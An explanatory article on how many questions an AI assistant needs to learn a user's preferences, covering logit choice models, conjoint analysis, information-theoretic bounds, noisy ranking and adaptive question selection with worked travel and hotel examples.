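# How few questions an AI needs to learn what a user values

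## What does it mean to learn a person's values by asking?

Preference elicitation, or elicitation for short, means finding out what a person prefers by asking questions. Market researchers use it to price products, and transport economists use it to forecast traffic. AI assistants now need it too, because they have to know what a person wants in order to book, buy or write on that person's behalf. A survey company can pay a respondent to answer questions for half an hour, but an assistant in the middle of an errand can ask far fewer questions. The number it may ask before it must act is its question budget.

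Suppose an assistant that books trips asks a user to choose between two ways of getting to the same city, a 3-hour trip for €120 or an 8-hour trip for €60. The user picks the 3-hour trip, paying €60 more to save 5 hours, which suggests that an hour saved is worth more than €12 to them. Someone who picked the 8-hour trip would presumably value an hour at less than €12. A second question with a different price gap could then test €20 or €6 an hour.

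The inference depends on the trips differing in nothing else the user cares about and on the user answering without error. Both assumptions fail often enough that economists built models to account for this.

### Utility, partworths and noisy choices

Utility is a number that stands for how good an option is for a particular person. Nobody can observe it. A glossary in 2026 transport research for the UK government calls it a theoretical construct, which analysts infer from choices or from surveys. For trips it is convenient to count utility in euros:

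$$U = -\text{price} - v \times \text{hours}$$

Here $v$ is what an hour is worth to the user. If $v$ is €20, the 3-hour trip scores −120 − 60 = −180 and the 8-hour trip scores −60 − 160 = −220, so the faster trip scores €40 higher.

Each term in the sum is a partworth, the amount that one feature adds to or takes from an option's value for a given person. Eight hours of travel has a partworth of −€160 for this user. A change of trains or a 5 a.m. departure would add further terms. The assumption that partworths can be added together is fairly strong. It implies that a change of trains lowers a trip's value by the same amount whether the trip is short or long, and with or without luggage.

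People also fail to pick the option with the higher utility. They misread a price, or click without thinking, or can't decide. An answer that does not match the person's own preferences is a response error, and the usual way to allow for it is the logit rule:

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (U_A - U_B)}}$$

Statisticians call this two-option case the Bradley–Terry model, and AI researchers often call the general version Boltzmann rationality. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that at β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit the person always chooses the best option. If β is 0.05 per euro, a value chosen for illustration, the €40 advantage gives an exponent of 2, and the user picks the 3-hour trip 88% of the time. A user who values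 an hour at exactly €12 picks it half the time.

A user with $v$ = €16 and β = 0.1 would also produce that 88%, so an AI that repeats one question cannot distinguish a careless person with a strong preference from a careful person with a weaker one. It can if it varies the prices and durations, because $v$ determines where the user's choice switches and β determines how sharply.

The economist Daniel McFadden ran the best-known early test of logit models. In Access Magazine, he describes surveying San Francisco commuters before the BART rail system opened and forecasting that it would carry 6.3% of work trips. The official forecast was about 15%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden adds that his team was partly right for the wrong reasons, because it had overestimated how far people would walk to a station and how much they would use buses once BART was running. Errors like these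 can cancel in a population total, but that doesn't help an assistant with only one user.

The parameter β also describes only random errors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to framing effects and loss aversion, which push people's answers in a particular direction, and no value of β reproduces that.

### What one answer is worth

Before asking anything, the assistant needs a prior, which is the probability it assigns to each thing the user may want. Suppose it starts with four equally likely values the user may place on an hour. The user then picks the 3-hour trip. Following Bayes' rule, the assistant multiplies each value's prior probability by the chance, under the logit rule, that a user with that value would pick this trip. It then rescales the results to add up to 100%, which gives the posterior.

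| Value of an hour | Prior | Chance of picking the 3-hour trip | Posterior after that pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| €4 | 25% | 12% | 6% |
| €8 | 25% | 27% | 13% |
| €16 | 25% | 73% | 37% |
| €20 | 25% | 88% | 44% |

So the answer does not prove that an hour is worth more than €12. It raises the probability from 50% to about 81%.

Entropy puts a single number on how much uncertainty remains. For probabilities $p_i$ it is

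$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair yes-or-no question. Four equally likely values make 2 bits. The posterior in the table has an entropy of about 1.68 bits, so the answer removed roughly a third of a bit. A user who never slipped would have ruled out €4 and €8 altogether, leaving 1 bit. The mere possibility of error cost about two thirds of what the question could have delivered. (The reduction that a system can expect before it hears the answer is the expected information gain, which many adaptive methods use to choose questions.)

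### Conjoint analysis

Conjoint analysis is a survey method that infers how much people care about each feature from their judgements of whole options. It grew out of mathematical psychology, in particular a 1964 paper by Luce and Tukey on measurement. Paul Green and Vithala Rao brought it into marketing in 1971. Green (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalls that the two had been working on maps of how consumers perceive products and saw conjoint analysis as a set of tools to complement those maps.

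The number of combinations was the difficulty from the start. *Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis* (Green, Krieger and Wind, 2001) describes a study of credit cards with 12 features, such as the annual fee, the cash rebate and baggage insurance. Each feature had between two and six levels, giving 186,624 possible cards. The researchers selected 64 of them, enough to estimate the value of each level (its partworth), provided that the value of a card is the sum of the values of its levels. Each respondent saw only eight cards, and the researchers combined those judgements with separate ratings of the individual features.

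In the standard format today, respondents choose between options rather than rate them. As *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) describes it, they see two or more complete options side by side, choose one, and repeat this for a series of tasks. For trips, the options might appear in a table with rows for price, duration and number of changes. Software then finds the partworths that best explain the choices. Dividing the partworth of an hour by that of a euro gives the number of euros the user would pay to save an hour. Adaptive versions, which pick later comparisons based on earlier answers, date from the 1980s.

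People are not good at answering questions like "What is an hour worth to you?", which is why an assistant might show them trips instead. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) starts from the observation that stated preferences leave out trade-offs that concrete options reveal. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), Ellis and Huang had 267 people make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. The AI (Claude Opus 4.5) correctly predicted 74% of a person's choices in a new set when it saw their 13 choices, and 71% when it saw their written instructions instead. With only two choices, it predicted as well as it did with the instructions.

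Three percentage points is a small gap, and the choice data probably had an advantage because most of the new lotteries were slight variations on the old ones. The more telling result is that instructions an AI wrote in the subjects' place predicted about as well as the choices did. So words can convey the information, but many people struggle to find the right ones. About a quarter of the subjects did communicate better through their own instructions than through their choices.

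### Three things that go by the name of "values"

So far "values" has meant trade-offs in a decision, like price against time. Researchers also use the word for a person's tastes in an assistant's answers and for moral or political convictions. The methods above suit some of these three much better than others.

Partworths work best for decisions that involve trade-offs. Even Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who argue that preferences are a poor stand-in for human values, leave room for learning a reward function in narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh their values on one scale. Booking a trip is about as good an example as there is, but even here some requirements can't be traded off. A user who must arrive by 6 p.m. gets nothing from a cheap trip that arrives at 7, so the assistant should treat the deadline as a constraint and leave it out of the sum of partworths.

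Users' tastes in answers include how long and formal they should be and how much an assistant should do unprompted. Each of these could have a partworth, but its value would change with the situation. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of what assistants remember about how users like to interact, reviews experiments on such settings. In most of them, the better setting depended on the request, the circumstances or what the user already knew. In one, people found a formal chatbot more appropriate only when it asked for their medical history. A model can use separate partworths for separate situations, but learning them takes more questions.

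Ratings of answers also reflect qualities that nobody asked about. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) collects evidence that people prefer responses that agree with them and judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are, and that models imitating human judgements favour long responses. When *PRISM-X* (2026) tested personalised models on real people, its fine-tuned models wrote longer replies, and people preferred longer replies. After the researchers adjusted for length, the model tuned to individual users still had a significant advantage, while another fine-tuned variant lost much more of its advantage. So there seems to be something personal to learn from ratings beyond a general preference for longer text.

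Moral convictions are harder to capture with partworths than material preferences are. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) notes that moral convictions concern harm to others and aim at impartiality, whereas a material preference concerns what is best for oneself. Researchers can still show someone two patients who need the same kidney, ask who should get it, and fit partworths for years of life gained or number of dependants. This doesn't require assuming utilitarianism, since a past crime can have a partworth too. But a person may decide by a short chain of rules instead of adding up partworths, and in the paper's simulations a linear model then kept making errors no matter how many comparisons it was given.

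People's answers also change when a question is repeated. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked the same people about the same kidney cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, people gave an answer other than their usual one roughly 10–18% of the time. On cases where nearly everyone agreed, people in the larger of the two studies (82 people) gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. These consistent answers are less useful for elicitation, because a system learns almost nothing about an individual from a question that everyone answers the same way.

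Comparison questions don't work for some convictions. *Protected Values* (1997) describes values that people refuse to trade against others, especially against money, and suggests that they express rules about actions rather than judgements about consequences. *The price of your soul* (Berns, Bell and colleagues, 2012) likewise notes that people typically resist exchanging sacred values for material benefits. A user who refuses to fly on principle will choose the train over the flight at any discount, so the partworth of flying heads towards minus infinity. The assistant would do better to ask once whether the user rules anything out, and store the reply as a rule. It should be somewhat open to revising the rule, since some protected values give way when someone challenges them.

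A person may also have no preference to find. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that preference data cannot reveal a person's values where a choice is hard because the person prefers neither option. Under the logit rule, someone who picks each option half the time values them equally. But a person torn between a job near ageing parents and a better job abroad does not value the two equally. If they did, an extra €10 of salary would decide the choice, and it doesn't. Partworths cannot represent the difference between being torn and being indifferent.

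### When an assistant should save the question

Questions take up the user's time and tire them. Brauner's survey software allows at most six features, on the grounds that respondent fatigue climbs sharply beyond that. Those respondents have agreed to answer questions, which an assistant's user may not have. Many questions are also unnecessary because the answer wouldn't change the choice. If the alternative to the 8-hour trip at €60 were a 4-hour trip at €65, anyone who values an hour at more than €1.25 would prefer the faster trip. Every value in the table above is higher than that, so the assistant can book the faster trip without asking.

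Where the answer does matter, the simplest substitute for asking is a default, such as the average user's value of time. *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time* (Buchholz, Doval and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1.9 million requests on Liftago, a taxi app in Prague on which drivers bid for each ride and riders choose between cheaper cars and quicker ones. Riders valued an hour of waiting at 13.21 dollars on average, but the top quarter valued it about 3.5 times as highly as the bottom quarter. Most of the variation came from differences between riders that observable circumstances did not explain. The dollar figure does not carry over directly to other kinds of travel time, such as sitting on a train, but with a spread this wide, an average is a reasonable prior and a poor substitute for knowing the user. British transport planners deliberately apply standard values of non-work travel time,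 so that a richer traveller's hour does not count for more than a poorer one's. A standard value is sensible for planning a motorway but bad for booking a holiday, which should reflect the traveller's own preferences.

Past behaviour is more personal. Buchholz and colleagues could estimate lasting differences between riders without a survey because the same people kept coming back. But past bookings are often ambiguous. A user who has always taken the fast train may have been paying for speed, comfort or the only evening departure, and if the three always came together, no number of past bookings can show which mattered. Knowing how riders differ also lets a seller raise the price for those who care least about price. In the simulations by Buchholz and colleagues, moving from uniform to personalised prices left 62.5% of riders better off but slightly reduced the average rider's welfare, because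 the least price-sensitive paid more.

An assistant with memory can reuse an answer instead of asking again. Because tastes depend so much on the situation, it needs to store the circumstances along with the answer. Someone who prefers the fast trip on a work day, when an employer is paying, may not prefer it for a family visit.

Some assistants now check with the user before they act. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) tested a prototype that adapts its timing, independence and style to each user. Participants saw pairs of replies to the same situation in random order, one from the prototype and one from a version without personalisation, and preferred the personalised reply in 62% of comparisons. They explained that they favoured replies that left them in control, for instance by asking before taking action. However, the replies differed in several ways at once, so the 62% does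 not isolate the effect of asking, and participants disagreed about which direction they preferred on the same broad dimensions. The value of asking also depends on the stakes. Ellis and Huang imagine a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and ends up with a non-refundable ticket and an extremely long layover, so a question about layovers would have been worth the interruption.

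## What is the smallest number of questions in theory?

With four equally likely values for an hour of travel, a user who never slips can settle the matter in two answers. No choice of question could settle it in one, for a reason that applies to much larger problems too. A system that asks $L$ yes-or-no questions can receive at most $2^L$ different sequences of answers. Its conclusion depends only on the sequence it receives, so it can reach at most $2^L$ conclusions. If it has to tell $N$ possibilities apart, then

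$$2^L \ge N, \quad \text{so} \quad L \ge \log_2 N$$

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) applies this limit to groups of people who each accept some gambles and reject others. The minimum number of questions grows in proportion to the number of people and the number of possible outcomes, but only with the logarithm of the precision. Offering a third reply, such as "too close to call", raises the limit to $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits.

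Suppose an hour is worth somewhere between €0 and €64 to the user, and the assistant wants to place that value in one of 64 one-euro intervals. The bound is $\log_2 64 = 6$ answers, and the assistant can reach it by halving the remaining range with each question, as long as the user's answers are error-free. It first offers a 3-hour trip against an 8-hour trip that costs €160 less. If the user picks the fast trip, they value an hour at more than €32, so the next question uses a price gap of €240, which tests €48 an hour. If they pick the slow trip, the next gap is €80, which tests €16 an hour.

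A fixed questionnaire needs 63 questions to make the same distinctions. Without a comparison at €17 an hour, someone at €16.50 and someone at €17.50 would give identical answers, and this is true for each of the other 62 boundaries.

The gap between 6 and 63 comes from the kind of question people can answer. If users could say whether their value in whole euros was odd, and answer five similar questions about its binary digits, six questions written in advance would be enough. But an AI can't ask these questions by having users choose between two trips.

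### Ranking 100 hotels

Suppose the assistant wants to know how the user would rank 100 hotels. There are 100! possible orders, so identifying the right one takes about 525 bits. A yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit, so the assistant needs at least 525 answers. Wang, Ghaddar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Noisy Sorting Capacity* that standard sorting methods come close to this minimum. But no user would answer that many questions.

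*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) shows how much the number of questions falls if preferences have structure. It treats each object as a point in a space with $d$ dimensions. For hotels, the dimensions might be price, distance from the centre and size, so $d = 3$. The user is a point in the same space, their ideal hotel, and prefers whichever hotel is closer to it. The system knows the hotels' positions in this space and has to find the user's. Utilities that add up partworths are a special case of this model.

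A one-dimensional example shows how the structure limits the possible rankings. Three hotels, A, B and C, stand in that order along a road, and a user wants to be as near as possible to some spot on it. The three midpoints between pairs of hotels divide the road into four stretches, and every spot within a stretch gives the same ranking. So only four of the six conceivable rankings are possible. The other two put B last, which can't happen because no spot on the road is closer to both A and C than to B.

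With three dimensions, the midpoint between two hotels becomes a plane halfway between them. Comparing the hotels means asking which side of that plane the user is on. The 100 hotels form 4,950 pairs, and their planes cut the space into cells, with one ranking per cell. The number of cells is about

$$\frac{n^{2d}}{2^d\, d!}$$

There are about $n^2/2$ cuts, and the number of cells is roughly the number of ways to pick $d$ of them. With 100 hotels and three features, this gives around 20 billion rankings, or about 34 bits. By the counting argument, any method needs at least about 34 answers, compared with 525 for an arbitrary ranking. Doubling the number of hotels adds only about 6 bits.

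A lower bound does not guarantee that any method gets near it. Jamieson and Nowak propose an algorithm that shuffles the hotels and adds them to the ranking one at a time. Before each comparison, it checks whether the cut passes through the region where the user can still be. If the whole region lies on one side of the cut, the earlier answers already imply the result, and the algorithm fills it in. Otherwise, the comparison is ambiguous and the user has to answer it.

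Very few comparisons are ambiguous. Once the algorithm has ranked $k$ hotels, the region is small, and the chance that a new cut crosses it is roughly proportional to $d/k^2$. The next hotel brings $k$ new comparisons, and the user has to answer about a constant times $d/k$ of them. Over all the hotels, the user answers at most a constant times $d \log_2 n$ questions on average. In simulations with 100 objects and between 1 and 100 dimensions, the algorithm never needed more than twice the lower bound. If the same holds for three dimensions, which the simulations did not include, about 70 questions would be enough to predict all 4,950 comparisons.

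The theorem concerns the average over equally likely rankings, and some rankings take more questions than that. Even in two dimensions, objects placed along a parabola can create a cell with $n-1$ sides. A user in that cell has to answer all $n-1$ comparisons, because crossing any one side changes the ranking.

### Why random comparisons do so badly

A random questionnaire has the same problem, because to fix the ranking it must include the comparison behind every side of the user's cell, and a cell has at least $d$ sides. If a researcher draws $m$ of the 4,950 pairs at random, the chance of including three particular pairs is about $(m/4950)^3$. An even chance of including all three therefore takes about 3,900 questions.

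Getting every pair right is a harsh standard, though, and random comparisons do better when a rough picture is enough. Massimino and Davenport (2018), in *As you like it*, proved that they can locate a user to within an error of $\epsilon$ with a number of questions roughly proportional to $d/\epsilon$. So halving the error means doubling the questionnaire. Adaptive questioning can do much better, but there is a limit to that as well. Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, showed that after $i$ answers no strategy can have a mean squared error below

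$$\frac{d \cdot 2^{-2i/d}}{2\pi e}$$

when the user is equally likely to be anywhere in a cube with sides of length 1. Under this bound, every $d$ answers can at best halve the typical error. With three features, a tenfold gain in accuracy costs at least 10 more answers. A random questionnaire would need to be about ten times as long.

The difference also shows up in tests of working algorithms. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, simulated users who weigh six objectives, such as years of life gained and fairness to disadvantaged patients. Random questioning did not reach the target accuracy within 250 questions, while the adaptive method chosen for the study needed fewer than about 50. When the researchers tried that method on real people, the 26 who finished answered 40 questions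 on average (range 17 to 74). Even 40 well-chosen questions are a lot, and the people who gave up did so after about eight.

### What wrong answers cost

Plain halving is fragile because one wrong answer permanently discards the user's true value. In the trip example, if each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, all six are right only 53% of the time.

Information theory gives the minimum price of guarding against this. If an answer is wrong with probability $p$, it carries at most $1 - H(p)$ bits, where $H(p)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $p$. Wang and colleagues explain why by treating the respondent as a noisy communication line, with the correct answer going in and the actual response coming out. At a 10% error rate an answer carries at most about 0.53 bits, and at 20% only 0.28. These rates are realistic, since people departed from their usual answer 10–18% of the time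 on controversial kidney cases. Dividing the number of bits by these limits gives the approximate minimum number of answers:

| Goal | Bits | No errors | 10% errors | 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of an hour, 64 steps | 6 | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| Ranking of 100 hotels, three known features | 34 | 34 | 65 | 123 |
| Ranking of 100 hotels, no structure | 525 | 525 | 988 | 1,887 |

These are averages for a system that ends up right nearly every time, and high certainty takes more questions. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) includes a formula for searches like the one in the first row. If 10% of answers are wrong and the final result can be wrong only 1% of the time, the formula gives about 16 questions instead of 12. It is exact only for very long lists, so 16 is a rough guide.

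Assuming a constant error rate also underestimates the number of questions needed, because people make the most errors when two options are nearly equal. Under the logit rule with β at 0.05 per euro and two trips that differ by 5 hours, a user who values an hour at €1 more than the tested threshold picks the faster trip only 56% of the time. Each such answer gives about a hundredth of a bit of information, so finding the exact euro could take hundreds of questions.

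*Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) studies this kind of search and compares it to finding the dose of a substance that kills half a population. The algorithm accepts any threshold where the answers split close enough to 50–50. In the trip example, accepting any split between 40–60 and 60–40 would put the estimate within about €1.60 of the user's true value. In the worst case, the number of answers needed grows with $\log n / \epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated distance from an even split, so halving the tolerance roughly quadruples that number.

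### Errors that a person repeats

The obvious way to reduce errors is to repeat the question and take the majority answer. If the errors are independent, asking three times cuts a 10% error rate to 2.8%. But this wastes information, because the majority alone does not distinguish a 3–0 vote from a 2–1 vote. Each of the three answers then contributes about 0.27 bits, half of what it could.

The bigger problem is that people often repeat their errors. A user who takes "city centre" to mean the old town will misjudge the same two hotels the same way every time. Jamieson and Nowak call such errors persistent and regard them as natural when the answers come from a single person. If two rankings differ in only one comparison and the user always gets it wrong, repeating the question will never reveal the error. The kidney study's 10–18% excludes such errors because the study measured only how consistent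 people were.

*Noisy sorting without resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) studies the case where each pair gets only one answer, which may be wrong. Even with answers for all pairs, nobody can recover the exact order of a long list, because the order of two neighbours depends mainly on one unreliable answer. But the ranking that best fits the answers is close to the true one. Items are off by a bounded number of places on average, however long the list is, and the most misplaced item is off by a number that grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

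Asking about other pairs helps when repeating a question doesn't. To decide between hotels A and B, the robust version of Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm picks other hotels that probably rank between them and asks the user to compare each with A and with B. A hotel that loses to A and beats B counts as a vote for A. If A and B are close in the ranking, there are too few hotels between them for this to work, so the algorithm skips that pair.

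Jamieson and Nowak tested the algorithm on human judgements of how similar 100 sounds are, placing the sounds in a space of two or three dimensions. In three dimensions, it used 18.5% of the possible comparisons, or roughly 900 for each ranking, and got 29% of pairs wrong. A fit that used all the similarity judgements got 21% wrong. The algorithm lost relatively little accuracy by skipping most comparisons, but it still used far more than 34.

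### Learning enough to choose

A user who needs one hotel room doesn't need a complete ranking. By the counting argument, identifying the best of 100 hotels takes about 7 answers, compared with 34 for ranking them with three features. Without any structure, the true minimum is 99, because every hotel except the best must lose at least one comparison, but this is still far below the 525 for a complete ranking. Finding only the best item also keeps its advantage when people make errors. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017) presents a method for this that needs a number of comparisons proportional to the number of items, under fairly broad assumptions about how people err.

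When the features are known and utility is additive, the number of comparisons needed to find the best option grows with the logarithm of the number of options, times a factor that depends on their geometry. Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* and applied it to options assembled from parts. For example, a holiday with 20 optional extras has over a million versions. Adding a 21st extra doubles the number of versions but raises their bound by only a little over 10%, because the bound grows roughly with the square of the number of parts. Choosing which comparisons to make can still take a computer exponentially long.

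*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) distinguishes predicting a person's choices from recovering the weights behind them. Suppose every pair in a dataset contains one trip that is both cheaper and faster. If the person answers without errors, the choices are perfectly predictable but give no information about how much money an hour is worth to them. An assistant that will only face pairs like these doesn't need to learn the weights. If the system can choose the comparisons itself, learning the weights of $m$ features to accuracy $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $m \log(\sqrt{m}/\epsilon)$ error-free answers.

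The original choice between two trips, with its threshold of €12 an hour, needs only one bit instead of six. Users who value an hour at close to €12 are the hardest to classify, but mistakes about them also lose the least utility. Someone who values an hour at €13 loses only €5 of utility if the assistant books the slow trip.

### What the bounds take for granted

The drop from 525 bits to 34 depends on the system knowing which features matter and how each option scores on them. If the user cares about street noise and the data has no column for it, some answers will look like persistent errors. Something like this may have happened with the sounds, where even a model fitted to all the judgements got 21–23% of pairs wrong.

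The shape of the utility function matters just as much. Zilberstein and colleagues proved that if a system knows only that more of each good thing is better, finding the best outcome for just two people can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. Their own algorithm assumes additive weights and is guaranteed to recover them within a small tolerance if the answers are error-free. The learned weights correctly predicted 76% of the participants' answers to ten further random questions, or 80% when replies of "too close to call" were excluded. The assumption of additivity may not be the main reason for the wrong predictions, because for the 13 participants who had explained their choices in writing, language models given those explanations predicted no better than the weights did.

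The theory also assumes that the user's preferences don't change during the questioning. An algorithm that asks only ambiguous questions is especially vulnerable to such changes, because it infers all the other comparisons from earlier answers. If a user first cares mostly about price and then decides the trip is a special occasion, the early answers will have ruled out the expensive hotels, and the algorithm will never ask about them again.

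## How does an adaptive method choose the next question?

Jamieson and Nowak's ranking algorithm takes comparisons in random order and skips any whose result it can already infer. Most adaptive methods are choosier. Before each turn they score the questions they could ask and pick the best one:

1. Start with probabilities for what the user may want (the prior).
2. Draw up a list of candidate questions.
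3. Score each candidate using the current probabilities.
4. Ask the question with the highest score.
5. Update the probabilities with Bayes' rule, then either act or return to step 2.

The methods differ mainly in how they score a question, and they can disagree about which one is best.

### Expected information gain

The usual score is expected information gain, which Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, trace to the statistician Dennis Lindley's work in 1956. Let $\theta$ stand for the user's profile, meaning what they want, and $y$ for their answer. The gain is the current uncertainty about the profile minus the uncertainty that will remain, on average, after the answer:

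$$\text{EIG} = H(\theta) - \sum_y P(y)\, H(\theta \mid y)$$

It also has a second form. The total uncertainty about the profile and the answer together is the same whichever of the two the system learns first:

$$H(\theta) + \sum_\theta P(\theta)\, H(y \mid \theta) = H(y) + \sum_y P(y)\, H(\theta \mid y)$$

Moving one term to each side gives

$$\text{EIG} = H(y) - \sum_\theta P(\theta)\, H(y \mid \theta)$$

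This is how unpredictable the answer is now, minus how unpredictable it would still be if the system already knew the user's profile. The second form is often easier to compute because there may be thousands of possible profiles but only two possible answers, and the system doesn't have to work out a new posterior for each answer.

Suppose a travel assistant considers four equally likely profiles. One user wants the cheapest trip and another wants the fewest changes. A third wants the quickest trip, and the fourth refuses to fly but otherwise also wants the quickest. The assistant has three candidate questions:

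- "Would you take a cheap direct coach, or a quicker train with one change?" The first two users prefer the coach and the other two prefer the train, but 5% of answers are wrong.
- "Are you willing to fly?" Only the fourth user says no, and nobody gets it wrong.
- "Do you like to travel in comfort?" The users who avoid changes or flights say yes 60% of the time and the others 40%, which amounts to an even split with 40% errors.

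| Question | Entropy of the answer | Entropy left if the user were known | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coach or train | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Willing to fly | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Comfort | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The first form gives the same results. If the user picks the coach, the first two profiles rise to 47.5% each and the other two fall to 2.5% each. This leaves 1.29 of the original 2 bits of uncertainty, a gain of 0.71. Picking the train leaves the same amount. With the flying question, one user in four says no, which leaves no uncertainty. The other users' answer leaves three equally likely profiles, or 1.58 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 1.19 bits, so the gain is 0.81.

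The assistant learns almost nothing from the comfort question, even though the user's answer is harder to predict than their answer to the flying question. People interpret "comfort" differently, so even knowing the user's profile would hardly help to predict the answer.

The scores also change after every answer, so the order of questions can't be fixed in advance. If the assistant asks about the coach first and the user picks it, the flying question's score drops from 0.81 bits to 0.17, because the user is now unlikely to be someone who refuses to fly. If the user picks the train instead, the score rises to almost exactly 1 bit.

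Uncertainty sampling is a simpler rule that picks the question with the least predictable answer. It uses only the first column of numbers in the table, so it ranks the comfort and coach questions equally, both ahead of the flying question. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the problem with a guessing game about famous people. Whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is nearly a coin toss, but it would still be one if the player knew who the person was. A travel assistant that used this rule could ask users to choose between two identical trips.

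If every question has the same error rate, the second column is constant and both rules choose the same question. Uncertainty sampling is therefore a reasonable shortcut when the questions are equally clear. It is a poor fit for the logit rule, under which people make the most errors when two options are close.

### Information about the answers that matter

Expected information gain counts every bit about the user equally, including bits that the assistant will never use. A different score measures how much an answer tells the system about other answers that it needs to predict. If $y^*$ is one of those answers, the score is

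$$H(y^*) - \sum_y P(y)\, H(y^* \mid y)$$

averaged over all the answers that matter. Its usual name is expected predictive information gain.

For instance, suppose the user is going to a town without an airport, and the assistant only needs to predict whether they would prefer the coach or the train. The coach question still provides 0.71 bits about that preference. The flying question now provides only 0.31 bits, because a user who is willing to fly could prefer either. So the coach question is now the better one to ask, even though the flying question reveals more about the user overall.

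*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) used this score to choose questions from the World Values Survey, which covers topics like religion, immigration and trust. The system could ask each of 848 people up to ten of 131 questions and had to predict their answers to others. Two questions gave it 70% of the improvement it could get from a person's full set of answers. It stopped on its own after eight questions on average, with about 94% of the improvement. Even the full improvement is modest, though. In a related test, a person's full answers raised prediction accuracy from 72.7% to 78.9%. VISTA did better than competing systems, but they used different models to make their predictions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its lead came from the way it scored questions.

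### What a question is worth

An assistant that has to make a decision can score a question by how much better the decision will be. This is the question's value of information:

$$\text{VOI} = \sum_y P(y) \max_a EU(a \mid y) \; - \; \max_a EU(a)$$

Here $EU(a)$ is the expected utility of taking action $a$. The first term is the expected utility if the assistant hears the answer before acting, and the second is the expected utility if it acts now. If the best action is the same whatever the user says, as in the earlier choice between a 4-hour trip at €65 and an 8-hour trip at €60, the two terms are equal and the question has no value, even if the answer would reveal a lot about the user.

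In the original choice, the user picks between a 3-hour trip for €120 and an 8-hour trip for €60, and an hour is equally likely to be worth €4, €8, €16 or €20 to them. The fast trip is €40 or €20 worse for users who value an hour at €4 or €8, and €20 or €40 better for those who value it at €16 or €20, so the two trips are equally good on average. If users made no errors, asking which trip they prefer would be worth €15, because half of them would get a trip that is €30 better on average. If they make errors according to the logit rule (β = 0.05 per euro), the question is worth about €10.

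So errors reduce the question's value by only a third measured in euros, compared with two thirds in bits, because the most likely mistakes are also the least harmful.

Measuring a question's value in euros also allows it to be compared with the effort of answering. A question worth €10 probably justifies a few seconds of the user's time, but one worth 10 cents may not.

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applied this idea to prenatal testing. A pregnant woman could have one of two tests for chromosomal abnormalities, or neither. Both tests increased the risk of miscarriage, and the more accurate one increased it more. The right choice depended on how she felt about the 108 possible outcomes in the model.

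The traditional way to measure such feelings is the standard gamble. The interviewer asks whether the person would rather have a given outcome for sure or take a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. The interviewer varies $p$ until the answer changes, then repeats the procedure for the next outcome. This takes a long time, and the questions become hardest near the end, when the person is almost indifferent between the two options.

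Chajewska and colleagues' algorithm instead jumps between outcomes, asking about the gamble with the highest value of information. There are infinitely many possible values of $p$, but they proved that the best one lies at a point where two courses of action are equally good, so the algorithm only has to check a limited number. It stops once the expected loss from acting on its current information falls below a threshold.

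They tested it on the recorded preferences of 51 women, using some to build the prior and the rest to answer the questions. With the looser of two thresholds, the algorithm asked 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the woman's age. With the stricter one, it asked 5.9 to 9. The first question was usually far from the point of indifference, which should make it easy to answer. But the answers came from records, so the test doesn't show how pregnant women would have coped with gambles about miscarriage.

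Calculating value of information can take a lot of computing because the system has to find the best action after every possible answer to every candidate question. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, found a shortcut for questions that ask the user to pick their favourite from a set of options. The best set to ask about is also the best set to recommend, the one from which the user's pick has the highest expected utility.

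To see why, take any set of trips the assistant might ask about. After each possible answer, the assistant would recommend some trip. Suppose it shows the user those recommended trips instead. The user can pick the one they like best, which is at least as good for them as the one the assistant would have picked. So the assistant can show trips that are both good and informative, and it never needs to invent hypothetical trips to ask about.

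The best trips to show together may not be the ones with the highest individual scores. *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) gives an example with four laptops. Half of the customers edit videos and care only about speed, and the other half travel and care only about battery life. Two of the laptops are compromises, each with an expected utility of 0.55, the highest of the four. Customers choosing between these two get an average utility of 0.6. Customers choosing between the fastest laptop and the one with the longest battery life get 1, and their choice reveals which kind of customer they are.

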